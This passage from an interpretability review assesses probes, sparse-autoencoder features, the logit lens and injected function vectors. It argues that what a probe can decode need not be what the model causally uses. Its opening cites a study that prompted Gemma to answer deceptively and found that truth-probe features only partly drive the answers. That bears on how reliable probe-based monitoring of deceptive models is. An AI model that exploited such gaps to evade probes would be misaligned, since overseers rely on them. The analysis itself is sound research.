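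In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe's direction into smaller parts. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true–false questions deceptively, and used a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They got 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. They ranked these features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

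Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on the number of features. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, although it shifted the probe's reading about five times as much (0.24, compared with 0.05). So some features mostly affect the probe's reading. But 6% is still well above the 1% flipped by ablating random features, and the gap between probe-only and shared features narrowed on held-out statements, where ablating them flipped 8.5% and 12.2% of answers, respectively.

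The probe's direction as a whole clearly matters in this model, since removing it flipped 18.1% of answers, but its role is less clear. In one test of the shared features, 86 of the 90 flips went from "true" to "false", and accuracy didn't improve. The features may encode a judgement about truth, or simply make the model more likely to answer "true".

Removing a decodable direction can even have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a small model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance. A linear direction separated repeated mentions from non-repeated ones, and the researchers expected that removing it would help if it caused the errors. Removing it instead lowered the right answer's lead from −0.753 to −1.072, while removing random directions had little effect. The model evidently uses something along this direction, but not in the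 way the repeated/non-repeated label suggested.

Sometimes a model does use a direction that decodes a property of the text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) took a direction that identifies the language of a text and added it to a Qwen model that was writing English. The share of Chinese characters in the output rose to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. Ablating the direction at layer 24 while the model was writing Chinese lowered the share from 89.0% to 17.6%, but ablating it in early and middle layers had little effect.

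Rodrigues and Kang's puzzle model and Tiwari and colleagues' study of deceptive answers show that a probe can mislead. Neither involves few-shot prompts or shows how often task probes mislead.

### Injection without a readable answer

Nadaf looked for cases where a task was readable but injection failed, and reports finding mostly cases where injection worked but the task was not readable. The study covers 12 tasks and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of a Llama, a Gemma and a Mistral model with seven to nine billion parameters. Eight wordings per task give 56 ordered pairs for each task and model, or 4,032 in all.

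The small losses between wordings in base Llama were typical. For tasks on which injection worked, the average loss was two to six percentage points, depending on the model. Vectors transferred no better between similar wordings, such as two questions, than between different kinds of wording (42.4% and 43.8% in base Llama). The wording that supplied the vector mattered much more. In base Llama, the antonym vector from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" (where {X} is the query) gave only 10% accuracy even in its own wording, while the one from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" gave 92%.

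To test whether the answer was readable, Nadaf used the logit lens, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. The lens applies the model's own decoder to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell) + b_U$$

Here $\text{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ and $b_U$ are the decoder's weights and offsets. The lens has no trained parameters of its own, so it can't memorise anything. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if its first token was among the ten with the highest scores, and a task as readable if the answer was readable on more than 10% of queries at the best layer.

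Injection counted as working if its accuracy, averaged over the eight wordings, was above 10%. The published classification doesn't follow this rule consistently. Accuracy on hypernyms in base Llama averages 8.5%, for example, but the study counts it as a success, apparently because one wording reached 40%. Applying the stated rule to the published accuracies gives a different picture:

| Answer readable with the lens | Injection works | Published count | Count using average accuracy |
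| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 58 | 53 |
| Yes | No | 3 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| No | No | 1 | 2 |

Injection without a readable answer is then about as common as a readable answer without successful injection. Three of the eight cases in the second row come from reversing a sentence's sentiment, where the lens had only two options, positive and negative, so a 10% threshold means little. The other five are still too many to support the claim that a readable answer almost guarantees successful injection. The averages also use the best layer and strength for each wording, which favours injection.

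### What the lens measured

The lens was used to look for the answer ("Nairobi"), not the task ("name the capital"). The main readings came from runs without injection, in which the models often failed. Base Llama got only 8% of capitals right in those runs. If a vector works by setting what later layers compute, we would expect the answer to be missing before the injection. The task must have been available in some form, since every prompt named it.

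The results for the most dramatic case also seem inconsistent. With the best wording, injecting a vector at layer 4 of base Llama raised accuracy on capitals to 88%. The lens detected the answer in at most 5.6% of runs without injection, and in at most 7.8% at any later layer after injection. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output scores, so if the model named the right capital 88% of the time, the lens should have detected it there.

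The results probably differ because the two measures had different criteria for a correct answer. The accuracy measure accepted the right capital anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens measure required one particular token to rank first. The model may have started with a line break, "the", or another version of the token, since tokenizers often have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space before it. In the first-letter task, the lens measure required the letter without a space, although a model completing "The first letter of apple is" would normally put a space first.

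After injection, the lens could decode many previously unreadable answers in Mistral, but hardly any in Llama and Gemma. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into Mistral's states but redirect the computation in the other two. Tokenization could also explain the difference. The families' tokenizers treat spaces differently, so the lens may have been checked for the right token more often in Mistral. Checking which token each model produced first would help settle this.

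The accuracy measure for first letters is also doubtful. It counted any output containing the letter as correct, so repeating the whole word would probably have passed. In instruction-tuned Gemma, injection scored 74.8% on this task, compared with 15% for five demonstrations. A vector that reproduced the few-shot computation shouldn't do so much better than the demonstrations it came from.

### Trained decoders

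An intermediate state might contain the answer in a form that the final decoder can't read. The tuned lens addresses this by training a correction for each layer. Nadaf used a simple version that rescales and shifts each coordinate to make the state resemble the last layer's state on the same prompt. This correction made the answer readable in only one of 14 previously unreadable cases (this part of the study counts 14 such cases, not ten).

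This test could hardly have succeeded for capitals in base Llama. The lens recovered the answer in only 5.6% of runs at the last layer, so a perfect imitation of that layer would also score 5.6%, as the tuned lens did.

Nadaf then trained a small neural network for each task and every second layer to predict the answer's first token, and tested it on inputs it hadn't seen in training. Following Hewitt and Liang, Nadaf also trained a control network on shuffled answers and counted a success only if the real network beat the control by at least five percentage points. Five of the ten cases became readable. On the first-letter task in instruction-tuned Gemma, the network scored 91.2% and its control 34.6%, while the logit lens had scored 8.1%.

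The other five cases remained unreadable, but four of them had little chance of success. Three involve naming an object's colour. There are only about eight colours, so a network that always lists the common ones will usually have the right one in its top ten. The controls scored 88–99%, which left the real networks almost no room to do better. The fourth involves synonyms, and most of its held-out answers had probably never appeared in training. A network trained from scratch cannot learn to produce a token it has never seen as an answer.

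On the past-tense task in base Llama, the trained network scored only 5.6%, while the logit lens, which has the advantage of using the model's own decoder, scored 67.8%. When the trained network fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent.

### Which conclusions survive

The evidence supports the difference in timing fairly well. In base Llama, vectors for plurals worked best at about layer 8, while the answer first became readable at layer 24. This fits Todd and colleagues' evidence that later layers carry out the task. The vectors also don't look like lists of answers. When Nadaf applied the decoder directly to them, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens on average were correct answers for the task, even though some vectors gave accuracy above 90%. The evidence also supports transfer between wordings, at least for open-ended prompts that name the task.

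Adding the same vector to every state shifts their average. The theorem behind LEACE implies that a linear classifier can then distinguish the injected states from the original ones better than guessing, at least at the layer of the injection. A decoder that checks for "Nairobi" can miss this shift completely, so the study doesn't show that function vectors work through directions that no linear probe can read.

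Erasing the task from ordinary few-shot runs would be a more direct test. In the table below, "decodable" refers to whatever each study tried to read, which in Nadaf's case is the answer:

| | Intervention changes the answer | Intervention has little effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decodable | *Steering the Language Axis*: the language of the output | *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*: a count |
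| Not decodable | Nadaf: country capitals in base Llama, though the lens may have looked for the wrong token | Nadaf: putting words in capitals in base Mistral, where five demonstrations also give only 8% accuracy |
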